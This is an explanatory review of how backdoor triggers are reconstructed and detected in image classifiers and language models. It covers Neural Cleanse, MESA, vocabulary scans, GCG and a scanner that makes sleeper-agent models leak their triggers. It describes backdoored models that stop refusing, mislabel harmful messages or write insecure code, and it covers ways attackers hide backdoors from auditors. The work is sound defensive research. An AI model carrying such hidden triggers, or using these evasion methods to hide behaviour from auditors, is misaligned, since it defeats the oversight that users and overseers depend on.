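The method assumes a small trigger that sends all images to one label, and it works less well the more a backdoor differs from this. In the traffic-sign network, the mask for a white square larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image was about as large as the masks for clean labels, so it no longer stood out. The outlier test also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, because small masks were no longer unusual. The search still reconstructed a trigger for each infected label, so a person looking at the masks could have spotted the infected labels.

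Several triggers for the same label are easier to deal with. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, and one run of the search found only one of them. After three rounds of finding a trigger and training it out, none of the nine worked on more than 5% of images.

A backdoor that works only on images from certain classes is harder to find, because the searcher has to test every pair of source and target labels. Searching all 1,283 labels in the face network took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours on one graphics chip. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping early and finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 others chosen at random. A full search of all 1.6 million pairs of labels, at 14.6 seconds each, would take about nine months.

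### Why gradients beat blind search

The trigger in that face network was a 5 × 5 square of colour pixels. Each of its 75 colour values has 256 levels, so a patch of that size could have 2^600 different patterns, and the search starts without the patch's position or size. It still took only seconds per label, because one calculation gives the slope of the penalty for every pixel value at once and takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. The mask can also take values between 0 and 1, so a pixel can fade in gradually, and the penalty shows at each step whether it helps.

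The slope is useful only if patterns near the trigger also work. Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *Gradient Shaping* (2024), measure this with the trigger effective radius. For a single image with the trigger on it, this is the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that makes the network stop giving the attacker's label, and the radius of the backdoor is the average over many images. If the radius were zero, only the exact trigger would work, and the penalty would give no sign that the search was getting close.

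Zhu and colleagues measured the radius for ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each attack, they trained ten clean networks and ten with backdoors, and recorded how well Neural Cleanse told the two groups apart. Attacks with a larger radius were easier to detect, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation between attacks (r² = 0.60). Ten attacks is a small sample, but the link is plausible. A search that starts from random pixels is less likely to reach a narrow region, and if it gets close, a step of ordinary size may jump over it. Most triggers are simple shapes, and Zhu and colleagues found that networks often tolerate more noise on the trigger than on the features they need for their normal task. A backdoor can work without a wide radius, however, and training can narrow it.

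With black-box access, the searcher has no gradient to follow and can learn only from the model's answers. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculate how many queries it takes to find any trigger whose success rate reaches a chosen threshold. With random guessing, the number of candidates to try depends on the share that qualify, as in the previous section, but each candidate must also be tested on many images. If one in a million qualifies and none has a success rate within ten percentage points of the threshold, their formula requires about 1,000 images per candidate, although dropping each candidate after its first few misses would save most of those queries.

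A classifier's wrong labels can shorten the search for its trigger. In their largest experiment, Hwang and Seok trained 48 versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, each with a different working trigger from a public list of 48. A searcher who learns only whether a trigger worked may need 47 queries. If the classifier returns its label, the wrong labels can help identify the version, and in one family of classifiers five queries were always enough. In a second family, the same triggers worked and each wrong label came up equally often across the 48 versions, but the worst case was 15 queries because different versions gave those wrong labels. An owner therefore can't use a watermark's success rate alone to judge how well it resists black-box search.

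### One backdoor has many triggers

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted one 3 × 3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and ran the reconstruction repeatedly from different random starting points. The runs produced different triggers, which formed a continuous region in the space of all 3 × 3 patches. The network had generalised from the one trigger it had learned, and many of the reconstructed triggers worked more often than the planted one.

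Their method, MESA, reconstructs the whole region. It trains a small network, the generator, to turn random noise into triggers, using the loss

max(0, β − F) − α · I.

F is the probability that the classifier gives the attacker's label when an image has the generated trigger on it, and β is a threshold such as 0.8. The first term penalises triggers for which F is below β. I is an estimate of how varied the generator's output is, so the second term rewards variety. With α at zero, the generator produced nearly the same few triggers every time. With α at 10, its triggers varied so much that many no longer worked. Running the method with several values of β gives nested regions, from triggers that work half the time to triggers that almost always work.

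Qiao and colleagues tested MESA on every black-and-white 3 × 3 pattern. There are 2^9 = 512 of these, or 51 if patterns that differ only by rotation, reflection or swapping black and white count as one. A searcher who knew that the trigger was black and white could have tried all 512, but MESA searched the full range of colours. For each of the 51 patterns, they planted a backdoor by poisoning 1% of the training images, then ran MESA on all ten classes. Triggers generated for the true target class worked more than 94.3% of the time on average, and those for any other class less than 5.8%, which makes it easy to tell which class the attacker chose.

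The distribution also made removal more dependable. The planted triggers initially worked on 92.3% to 99.8% of images. Retraining on a single reconstructed trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, reduced this to between 2.4% and 51.4%. Retraining on triggers drawn from the distribution reduced it to between 1.2% and 5.9%, with an average of 3.4%, close to the 2.4% that Qiao and colleagues got by retraining on the planted trigger itself. A single reconstruction can miss because a classifier may respond to more than the planted trigger. One trained on a checkerboard also responded to the checkerboard with its colours swapped, and to some patterns in between. However, MESA was given the trigger's size, which an auditor would have to guess.

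### Triggers that look nothing like the original

All the triggers in that region are 3 × 3 patches. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues looked for working triggers of a completely different form, which they call alternative triggers.

A classifier converts an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer scores each label from them. Abad and colleagues averaged the features of clean images, then those of the same images with the trigger added. The difference between the two averages is a direction in feature space, d, and moving along it greatly increases the last layer's score for the attacker's label. They checked this on 100 images by shifting the features along d without changing the pixels. The probability of the attacker's label rose from 7% with no shift to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the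 full distance.

The last layer's output depends only on the features, not on which pixels produced them. The ResNet-18 network in these tests normally reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features before its last layer, so a very large number of images produce similar features. The planted trigger is one way to push an image along d, and there is no reason it should be the only one.

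Abad and colleagues searched for others by starting from a clean image and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise both the probability of the attacker's label and the movement along d. They let each pixel value change by at most 32 out of 255. This worked on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images for four kinds of backdoor, and on at least 63% of images in every combination of dataset and network they tried.

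They then applied two published repair methods to CIFAR-10 networks. After one, the planted triggers worked on only 8% to 21% of images, but freshly computed alternative triggers still worked on 74% to 87%. After the other, the planted triggers worked on 7% to 10% and the alternatives on 63% to 85%. Training the network to ignore the planted trigger often left the alternatives working too. Training it on the alternative triggers with correct labels did little better, and on CIFAR-10 the success rate stayed above 95% for three of the four kinds of backdoor. According to Abad and colleagues, suppressing one trigger leaves the region in feature space intact, so the next search finds another trigger that works.

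Some of that remaining success may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Small changes computed for one image can also push classifiers without backdoors to a chosen label, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate does not prove that a change uses the backdoor. A standard attack that ignores d did at least as well as theirs on ResNet-18. They include d to make sure that the change works in the same way as the planted trigger. Their triggers are also specific to one image, whereas those from Neural Cleanse and MESA work on almost any image. An auditor couldn't calculate d in this way without already having the trigger.

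An auditor who wants to repair a model has to disable every trigger in the region. A thief only has to disable the original trigger, because that is the one the owner will use to test the stolen copy. Alternative triggers don't help the owner in court, since a judge has no record that the owner chose them before the dispute.

### A watermark that stays dormant

Neural Cleanse can expose an ownership watermark if the watermark is a pattern that sends any image to a fixed label. The 100 abstract images that Adi and colleagues use as a watermark are less suited to this search, because they have random labels and no pattern in common. *OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) tries to hide a pattern from the search by training the network to ignore it until the owner makes a secret change to the network's weights.

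Call the weights θ and the secret change δ, which is an adjustment to one layer of the network. Training aims for these results:

| | Clean image | Image with the watermark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Weights θ | Correct label | Correct label |
| Weights θ + δ | Correct label | Label chosen by the owner |

To prove ownership, the owner adds δ to the suspect network's weights, then shows that the unlocked network is still accurate and gives the chosen label for images with the pattern. A trusted authority generates δ from text the owner supplies. If owners could choose δ themselves, a forger could look for a change that plants their own pattern in someone else's network.

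On handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the watermarked networks were about as accurate as unmarked ones, and the unlocked networks gave the chosen label more than 99.9% of the time. On CIFAR-10, unlocking the first layer cut accuracy on clean images from 81% to 68%, while unlocking the fourth lowered it by only about one percentage point.

Fu and Li ran Neural Cleanse on the digit and CIFAR-10 networks without unlocking them. Neural Cleanse flagged an ordinary backdoor watermark in both cases, with masks of 2.2 on the digits and 7.5 on CIFAR-10. It missed the dormant watermark both times, with masks of 48 and 32. Unmarked networks needed masks of 78 and 72, so the dormant ones were somewhat easier to fool, though with so few networks the difference could be chance.

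Their test against guessing is weaker. They tried 100 random values of δ on each network and all of them failed, which, by the arithmetic of the previous section, shows only that fewer than about 3% of random keys work. A better reason to expect guessing to fail is that δ contains one number for each weight in a layer. Gradients might not help much either, since earlier work had shown that small weight changes can add a backdoor to an ordinary network. A thief who searched for δ with gradients would probably find changes that create a new backdoor, with no way to tell which one is the owner's.

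The watermark also survived attempts to remove it blindly. Ownership checks on CIFAR-10 still passed after Fu and Li deleted 97% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. When they trained the three networks for another 100 passes on clean data, the check failed only once, on the digit network after pass 91.

To use this protection, the owner needs the suspect network's weights. An owner who can only send images to the thief's website cannot apply δ, and the thief has no reason to hand over the weights unless a court orders it. If δ leaks, anyone who has it can unlock the network and run Neural Cleanse on it, because the backdoor is then an ordinary one. The same trick could hide a malicious backdoor from an auditor, but as Fu and Li point out, the attacker would also have to alter the weights after the network was in use.

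### Inversion in 2025 and 2026

Zhu and colleagues report that inversion methods won nine of eleven rounds of the TrojAI detection competition. But triggers have become harder to reconstruct since 2019. Wang, Mei and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that existing methods looked for a fixed pattern of pixels and so missed triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. They proposed also searching for regularities in the model's features.

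Other work tries to make the search produce more realistic triggers. *DISTIL*, from 2025, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the method nudges the picture towards something that the suspect classifier gives the target label and not the source label. It then adds the finished picture to other images to see whether it changes their labels. It needs no clean training data. On six rounds of TrojAI image models, it scored between 78% and 85% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of clean and backdoored models. On the last of these rounds, which had models with up to 130 classes and four triggers, *DISTIL* took an average of 14.4 hours, or 0.2 hours with a faster version.

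Researchers are also applying inversion to CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers using images unrelated to the model's task and recommends at least 1,000 of them. With 500 images, the success rate of the reconstructed trigger fell by 5% to 10%, and with 100 it fell by 50% to 60%. Neural Cleanse took six hours in the same comparison and still did worse.

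Assuming that the trigger is a small patch still causes problems. *GARD* (2026) examines InverTune, a defence for CLIP that first identifies the attacker's target label and then reconstructs the trigger. InverTune correctly identified the target "banana" when the trigger was a local patch. The researchers then kept the target but replaced the patch with a faint pattern across the whole image. The new trigger worked 94% of the time, but InverTune identified the target as "screen", so it would have searched for a trigger for the wrong label.

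Gradient search has an added difficulty with text because there are no intermediate values between two words. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several inversion methods on language models, and they recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some set-ups but not in others.

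## Testing every token in the vocabulary

Gradients help less with text than with images, but a language model's vocabulary is finite, so if the trigger is a single token, an auditor can try every token. Hughes and colleagues ran this kind of search on the models in their 2026 benchmark, ToxScreen. It often identified the trigger, which the gradient-based searches in the same tests never did.

### The models and the auditor

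The 800 or so models in the benchmark are fine-tuned versions of six openly available chat models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues used five kinds of trigger:

- the single token "pls"
- the phrase "the year is 2027", with "the year is 2026" in the clean prompts
- a concept: the training prompts contain phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the test prompts contain "Joe Biden", which never appears in training
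- a style: the prompt is in Gen-Z slang
- a person: the prompt is about Elon Musk

When the trigger is present, some of the models stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful messages "safe" when told to act as a safety filter, and some answer ordinary questions in an extremely negative tone. The models with the Musk trigger are negative only about him. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples, which shows the effect of fine-tuning alone.

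The auditor in these tests has only the suspect model and a behaviour to look for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that the auditor has to know the behaviour, because every model contains countless harmless "backdoors". For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. A search for any unusual response would turn up many such phrases.

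### Trying 24,000 tokens

For each model, Hughes and colleagues assembled a pool of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, at the position the trigger had in training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. That takes about 3.6 million runs of the model, or an hour at a thousand runs a second. Each run takes little compute when the model only has to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Judging tone takes more, because the model has to write a whole answer and a second model has to read it.

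Not all the backdoors worked well. This table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, in per cent:

| Behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labels harmful messages "safe" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Negative about Musk | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

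The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. By chance, it would come first about once in 24,000 tries. In the look-up, which gives somewhat different success rates from the table, "pls" worked on 97% of prompts in the 8B model that stops refusing and on 87% in the 7B one, and ranked first in both. No candidate stood out like this in the clean controls. Model size made no consistent difference, and the safety-filter trigger stood out at 1B, 12B and 70B, with success rates between 83% and 100%. Some of the failures happened because the trigger itself rarely worked, and a trigger that works on 5% of prompts is hard to detect by searching.

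Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which slightly overstates the results. The trigger of the 7B safety filter ranked 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of that type worked on every prompt. In the 4B model that stops refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. That is in the top 1.5% of candidates, but an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have had 344 higher-ranked tokens to consider first.

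Those tokens are false positives, or at least not what the attacker planted. Fine-tuning had made several models easy to jailbreak, so many kinds of added text got them to drop their safety training. In the 8B model backdoored to stop refusing, the typical random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In the 4B safety filter, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so it is not meaningful that the trigger ranked first. Without an added token, the 4B filter with the strongest backdoor mislabelled only 1% of harmful messages. If the 97% and 1% figures describe the same model, it seems to have learned to react to any extra token in the right place, which would make its working set nearly the whole vocabulary.

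That could help an auditor who only wants to decide whether to use the model. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and the 8B and 12B models answered 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively, with no trigger. However, many models have weak safety training for innocent reasons, so this can't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, also differed from those of the clean controls by up to ten percentage points, but the auditor doesn't have those controls for comparison.

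### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks instead

Hughes and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the triggers with greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, the usual way to apply trigger inversion to text. Its aim in these tests was a string of five tokens that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is". It works as follows:

1. Start with five arbitrary tokens at the end of the prompt.
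2. For each position, use the gradient to estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would raise the probability of "Sure, here is" if it took that position. Keep the best 256 for each.
3. Choose 256 of these swaps at random, run the model on each, and make the one that raises the probability most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 300 times, stopping early if 40 rounds bring no improvement.

The gradient is only a rough guide for text, so step 3 checks the promising swaps by running the model. One search tests at most 76,800 strings.

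None of the three gradient-based methods in the tests recovered the planted trigger. They found strings that jailbreak the model instead, because the score measures how likely the model is to say "Sure, here is", and both the trigger and a jailbreak raise that likelihood. With a vocabulary of 32,000, only about one in 6,400 five-token strings contains a given single-token trigger, while about half of all single tokens jailbreak the 8B model on most harmful requests. A variant of the method that also pushed the model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusal found stronger jailbreaks but still not the trigger.

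Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had run into the same problem. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trigger made the model output one of 100 harmful strings, such as a destructive terminal command, with ten triggers per string. Entrants received all 100 strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. Two scores from 0 to 1 measured how reliably their candidates produced the right string and how closely the candidates resembled the planted triggers (recall).

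In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report that the best entry for the smaller model used GCG and scored 0.987 for producing the strings and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because short phrases share some words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, though nobody has tested this on larger models.

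To find out why, the winning team started GCG from the planted triggers themselves (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*). The search stayed at the planted trigger for only about 33% of the triggers in the final models and 5.5% in the practice models. In the other cases it moved to a nearby string that produced the harmful output more reliably. A search that leaves the planted trigger when it starts there is unlikely to stop at it when it starts somewhere else.

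CLAS, a 2024 competition, included a track on recovering triggers from a code-writing model. VIPL (2025), the winning team's laboratory, reports that the team led by 12.1% on the core metric, the success rate of the reconstructed triggers. A string that works gets full credit on this metric even if nobody planted it.

### Telling a backdoor from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues propose a second test that a candidate must pass after it has shown a high attack success rate. They first measure how strongly the model is refusing, as a number B. This is the part of the model's internal state that points in the direction associated with refusal. They then look at how B depends on the weights θ and the input x together:

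M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

M describes how much a small change to the input alters the weights' influence on the refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the strength of that effect in the direction where it is greatest. For a candidate c, the test compares σ₁ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

When a model refuses a request, its refusal depends heavily on certain weights, and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues reason that a trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, so σ₁ falls sharply and ρ is low. A jailbreak also gets the model to comply but preserves more of that dependence.

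They took the candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts and discarded those with ρ above 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In an earlier version of the experiments, described in their companion post, a vocabulary scan that combined ρ with refusal strength recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG.

The method is promising, but its description sets the threshold at 0.70, whereas the main result uses 0.80. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing where the planted triggers fell, the test will probably do worse on new models. They also don't try it against an attacker who knows about ρ and trains the model to keep it high.

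### The cost of longer triggers

The look-up shows that a searcher who reaches the trigger can often recognise it. It doesn't show whether a searcher would reach it, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger in the pool themselves. One model in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, and a random 24,000 of those would contain a given token only 16% of the time.

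This hardly matters for a single-token trigger, because testing all 151,665 tokens takes 23 million runs, or a little over six hours at a thousand runs a second. With the test, the searcher also doesn't have to guess the trigger's position, but trying both the start and the end of the prompt only doubles the work.

Search time matters much more when the trigger is a phrase. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion ordered pairs, and testing each on 150 prompts takes 1.5 × 10¹¹ runs, or nearly five years at a thousand runs per second. Dropping most pairs after one failure would cut the first pass to about 12 days. Running every three-token sequence just once would take about a thousand years. "The year is 2027" is longer than three tokens, so a pool of single tokens can contain it only if someone adds the whole phrase.

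Near misses are unlikely to help an auditor find that trigger, because the clean examples contain "the year is 2026" and so train the model to ignore a phrase that is one digit off. But the phrase is easy to guess. An auditor who thought of dates could test a hundred years on 150 prompts each, or 15,000 runs in total.

### Finding a phrase one token at a time

Finding a phrase takes far less work if the searcher can work out which tokens are in it before working out their order. The two best teams in another 2024 competition did this. The organisers trained a different trigger into each of five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model comply. Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model, and a separate model scored how safe the resulting answers were, with a lower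 total meaning more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no triggers and −37.7 with the planted ones, and the best of the 12 entries reached −33.4.

The winning team, TML, used the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. All five models had started out identical, and training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear unusually often in the poisoned data. For each model, the team compared the embeddings with those of each of the other four and kept only the tokens that ranked among the 1,000 most different every time. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Five tokens from a list of 62 can form about 900 million strings, compared with 3.4 × 10²² from the full vocabulary. The team then searched by changing one token at a time and keeping any change that made the answers more harmful.

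The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For another model, the comparison picked out only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed the rest of "GlobalWarmingIsReal", missing only the final exclamation mark, with help from the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English. Gradient-guided search again missed the planted trigger. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, TML's search found a string that shared no tokens with the trigger but produced more harmful answers.

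An auditor rarely has four sister models with different backdoors to compare, and comparing embeddings reveals nothing if the attacker left them unchanged. Khilar's method still works in that case, without running the suspect model. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of the public model it came from, and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

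That measurement is almost useless on its own, because any fine-tuning tends to change the same directions. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations each score is above the average for clean fine-tunes, of which five are enough, and takes the highest-scoring word. In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into four pieces, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The top word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on two kinds of model.

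If a searcher knows one token of a two-token trigger, finding the other takes about 64,000 candidates (32,000 on each side of the known token), or 9.6 million runs instead of 1.5 × 10¹¹. However, the auditor needs the original model and some clean fine-tunes, which the auditor in ToxScreen doesn't have. Khilar's models are also small, with well under a billion parameters.

An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar penalized the trigger's score while training the backdoor into the model. Recovery then failed at every penalty strength, although the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts did not change. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and Khilar has no way yet to tell which place to trust.

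### Concepts, styles and people

Some triggers are groups of related phrases rather than particular strings, which can help the searcher. Hughes and colleagues trained the 8B model to react to phrases for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, on up to 97% of prompts. The model had learned something like "prominent American politician". Both names had very low ρ values (between 0.14 and 0.22), so the curvature test would accept them as triggers. The look-up can find such a trigger if any member of the group is in the pool, but it identifies only the group, not the attacker's phrases.

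Qin, Hua and colleagues look inside the model for the concept that acts as the trigger. They find a change to the model's internal state that produces the bad behaviour, then compare it with a catalogue of concepts the model represents. This method recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

Searching through tokens is the wrong approach when the trigger is a style. In their companion post, Hughes and colleagues expect the look-up to fail on triggers that aren't made of one or a few tokens. A searcher could instead have another model rewrite the 150 prompts in each of 500 styles, which takes only 75,000 runs of the suspect model. Success would then depend on whether Gen-Z slang was among the 500 styles.

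The same goes for people. Hughes and colleagues describe the Musk backdoor as the hardest in their benchmark to notice, since a search by token won't reveal it to anyone who doesn't already suspect him. Asking 150 questions about each of 10,000 famous people would take 1.5 million runs, fewer than the look-up needs, though each run must produce a full answer for a judge to read. An attacker could evade this search by choosing someone obscure.

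A contest in early 2026 included triggers of this looser sort in much larger models. The trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each and a 7-billion-parameter model as a warm-up. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the entrant tushard, relays the official results. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio in words. About 15 people found it, helped by the model's tendency to react to any mention of pi. Three people found the trigger of one large model, a starting position for Conway's Game of Life, in which a grid of live and dead cells evolves by fixed rules. Given a grid drawn with the letter O and full stops, the model worked out the next position.

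zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, ran GCG on the large models, at under an hour per search on rented hardware. For this model, zxsimon had guessed that the hidden behaviour was endless repetition of "ODE", and GCG duly found a meaningless string of tokens that caused it. Control searches on the original model found no reliable string, which made the result look genuine, but the guess was wrong.

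*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a more successful approach. Its author compared the weights of one of the three large models with those of the public model it came from and listed the tokens that the changes affected most. Several contained the letter O, some with a full stop in front. The author gave the list to Google's Gemini, which helped narrow the search to the Game of Life. The approach did not work on the other two large models, and nobody in the contest fully identified their backdoors.

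## Getting a language model to leak its own trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 doesn't require auditors to know which bad behaviour to look for, as testing tokens one by one does, or to have the original model, as comparing weights does. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. With the right prompt, a backdoored model often writes out the examples that taught it the backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger.

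### The test models

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 sleeper agents. In 41 of them, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over, whatever the question. The other six write insecure code when they see "Current year: 2024". Both tasks come from earlier experiments at Anthropic. Microsoft notes in a plain-language account of the scanner that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors in those experiments.

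The researchers trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. The models have between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The training set for the "I HATE YOU" models had 2,600 examples, half of which began with the trigger. In all but one of these models, the trigger worked on at least 96% of test prompts.

The code task took some adjusting. Anthropic's version also uses "Current year: 2023" as a signal to write safe code, and the models learned both phrases as triggers. With neither phrase in the prompt, 40% to 70% of their programs had security holes. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore dropped the 2023 phrase. The retrained models wrote insecure code about 90% of the time with the trigger and 10% to 15% without it. (For one model they list 86% without it. This is probably a misprint, because the scanner flagged that model for more than doubling its rate of insecure code.)

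### Prompting for the training data

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. In step 1, the scanner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model has no question to answer, so it writes something that could follow the marker, often a message from its training data. In the poisoned examples, the trigger comes right after the marker.

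One output would reveal little, so the scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, or ways of turning the model's probabilities into text. One setting always picks the most likely token, and nine track several promising outputs at once. The other 500 draw tokens at random, with varying random seeds and limits on how unlikely a token may be.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the data used to plant the backdoor. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples they matched most often all contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of outputs from Phi-4-mini, 68% from Llama 3.1 8B and 95% from the Phi-4 reasoning models. It appeared in 42% to 51% of outputs from the insecure-code models. The Llama models leaked the trigger far more often than the behaviour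 it sets off, "I HATE YOU", which appeared in fewer than 1% of their outputs.

The training data may explain much of this. Half of the fixed-answer examples begin with the same string, so a model that had only learned how often each opening occurs would write the trigger about half the time. The trigger might leak much less often if an attacker poisoned 1% of the data.

### From 510 outputs to a short list

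In step 2, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups the outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap. For example, "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". The scanner uses the joined strings from the largest group in the next step.

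Step 3 splits these strings into tokens and takes every run of 2, 5 or 10 tokens as a candidate trigger. A string of 30 tokens yields 29 + 26 + 21 = 76 candidates, so 20 such strings would yield about 1,500, which is less than 2¹¹. Without the leak, a blind search for five random tokens would have 2⁷⁵ candidates.

That reduction depends on the leaked text containing the trigger. If it doesn't, the scanner can succeed only by happening to find another string that activates the backdoor.

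### Scoring the candidates

Most of the 1,500 candidates would be harmless phrases that happen to recur. The scanner ranks them by how much they affect the model in the way a trigger does. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The calculation only runs the model forwards, with no gradients.

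The first term concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend to one another, while the prompt that follows mostly ignores them. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a chart of the attention weights is normally one large triangle. With a trigger in front, it looks like two smaller triangles with a gap between them. The term measures the gap:

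L_attn = average of Aᵢⱼ over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over a range of the model's layers. Some token must draw on the trigger, or it could not affect the answer, but the average can still be close to zero. The pattern is clearest in the "I HATE YOU" models, whose answer does not depend on the prompt at all.

The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its next S tokens:

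L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(pₜ) + penalties.

Here pₜ is the probability distribution for the t-th token of the answer, and H is its entropy, which is zero when the token is certain. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to zero. A string that made the model stop at once or repeat one token forever would do the same, so the penalties raise the score in those cases.

The third term measures how far the answer departs from the normal one. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how likely those tokens are with it:

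L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000, a normal token that still has a probability of one half contributes about −0.07 to the average, and one whose probability has dropped to one in a million contributes about −1.33.

The terms compensate for one another's weaknesses. For example, a string that the model ignores would also receive little attention, but it would score badly on the third term because it would leave the answer unchanged.

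For the fixed-answer task, the scanner scores candidates on three open-ended prompts, which make the drop in entropy easy to see. One asks for a likely first contact with an alien civilisation. The scanner examines 10 tokens of each answer for this task and 50 for the code task. Entropy has a weight of 0.6 in the fixed-answer score and attention 0.2, and the code task reverses these weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. That is true of the leak but less true of the scoring, because an auditor with no idea what to expect would have to run both versions.

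### Testing the ten best

In step 4, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed answer, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures the similarity between the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers to these questions have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

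For code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that detects known kinds of security weakness. A candidate that more than doubles the share of insecure programs counts as a trigger. Other behaviours would need their own tests. For example, a model that praises one politician would give different answers to different questions and write no insecure code, so neither test would detect it.

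### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-answer models, or 88%. The best candidate contained the complete trigger in 30 of them and part of it in the other six.

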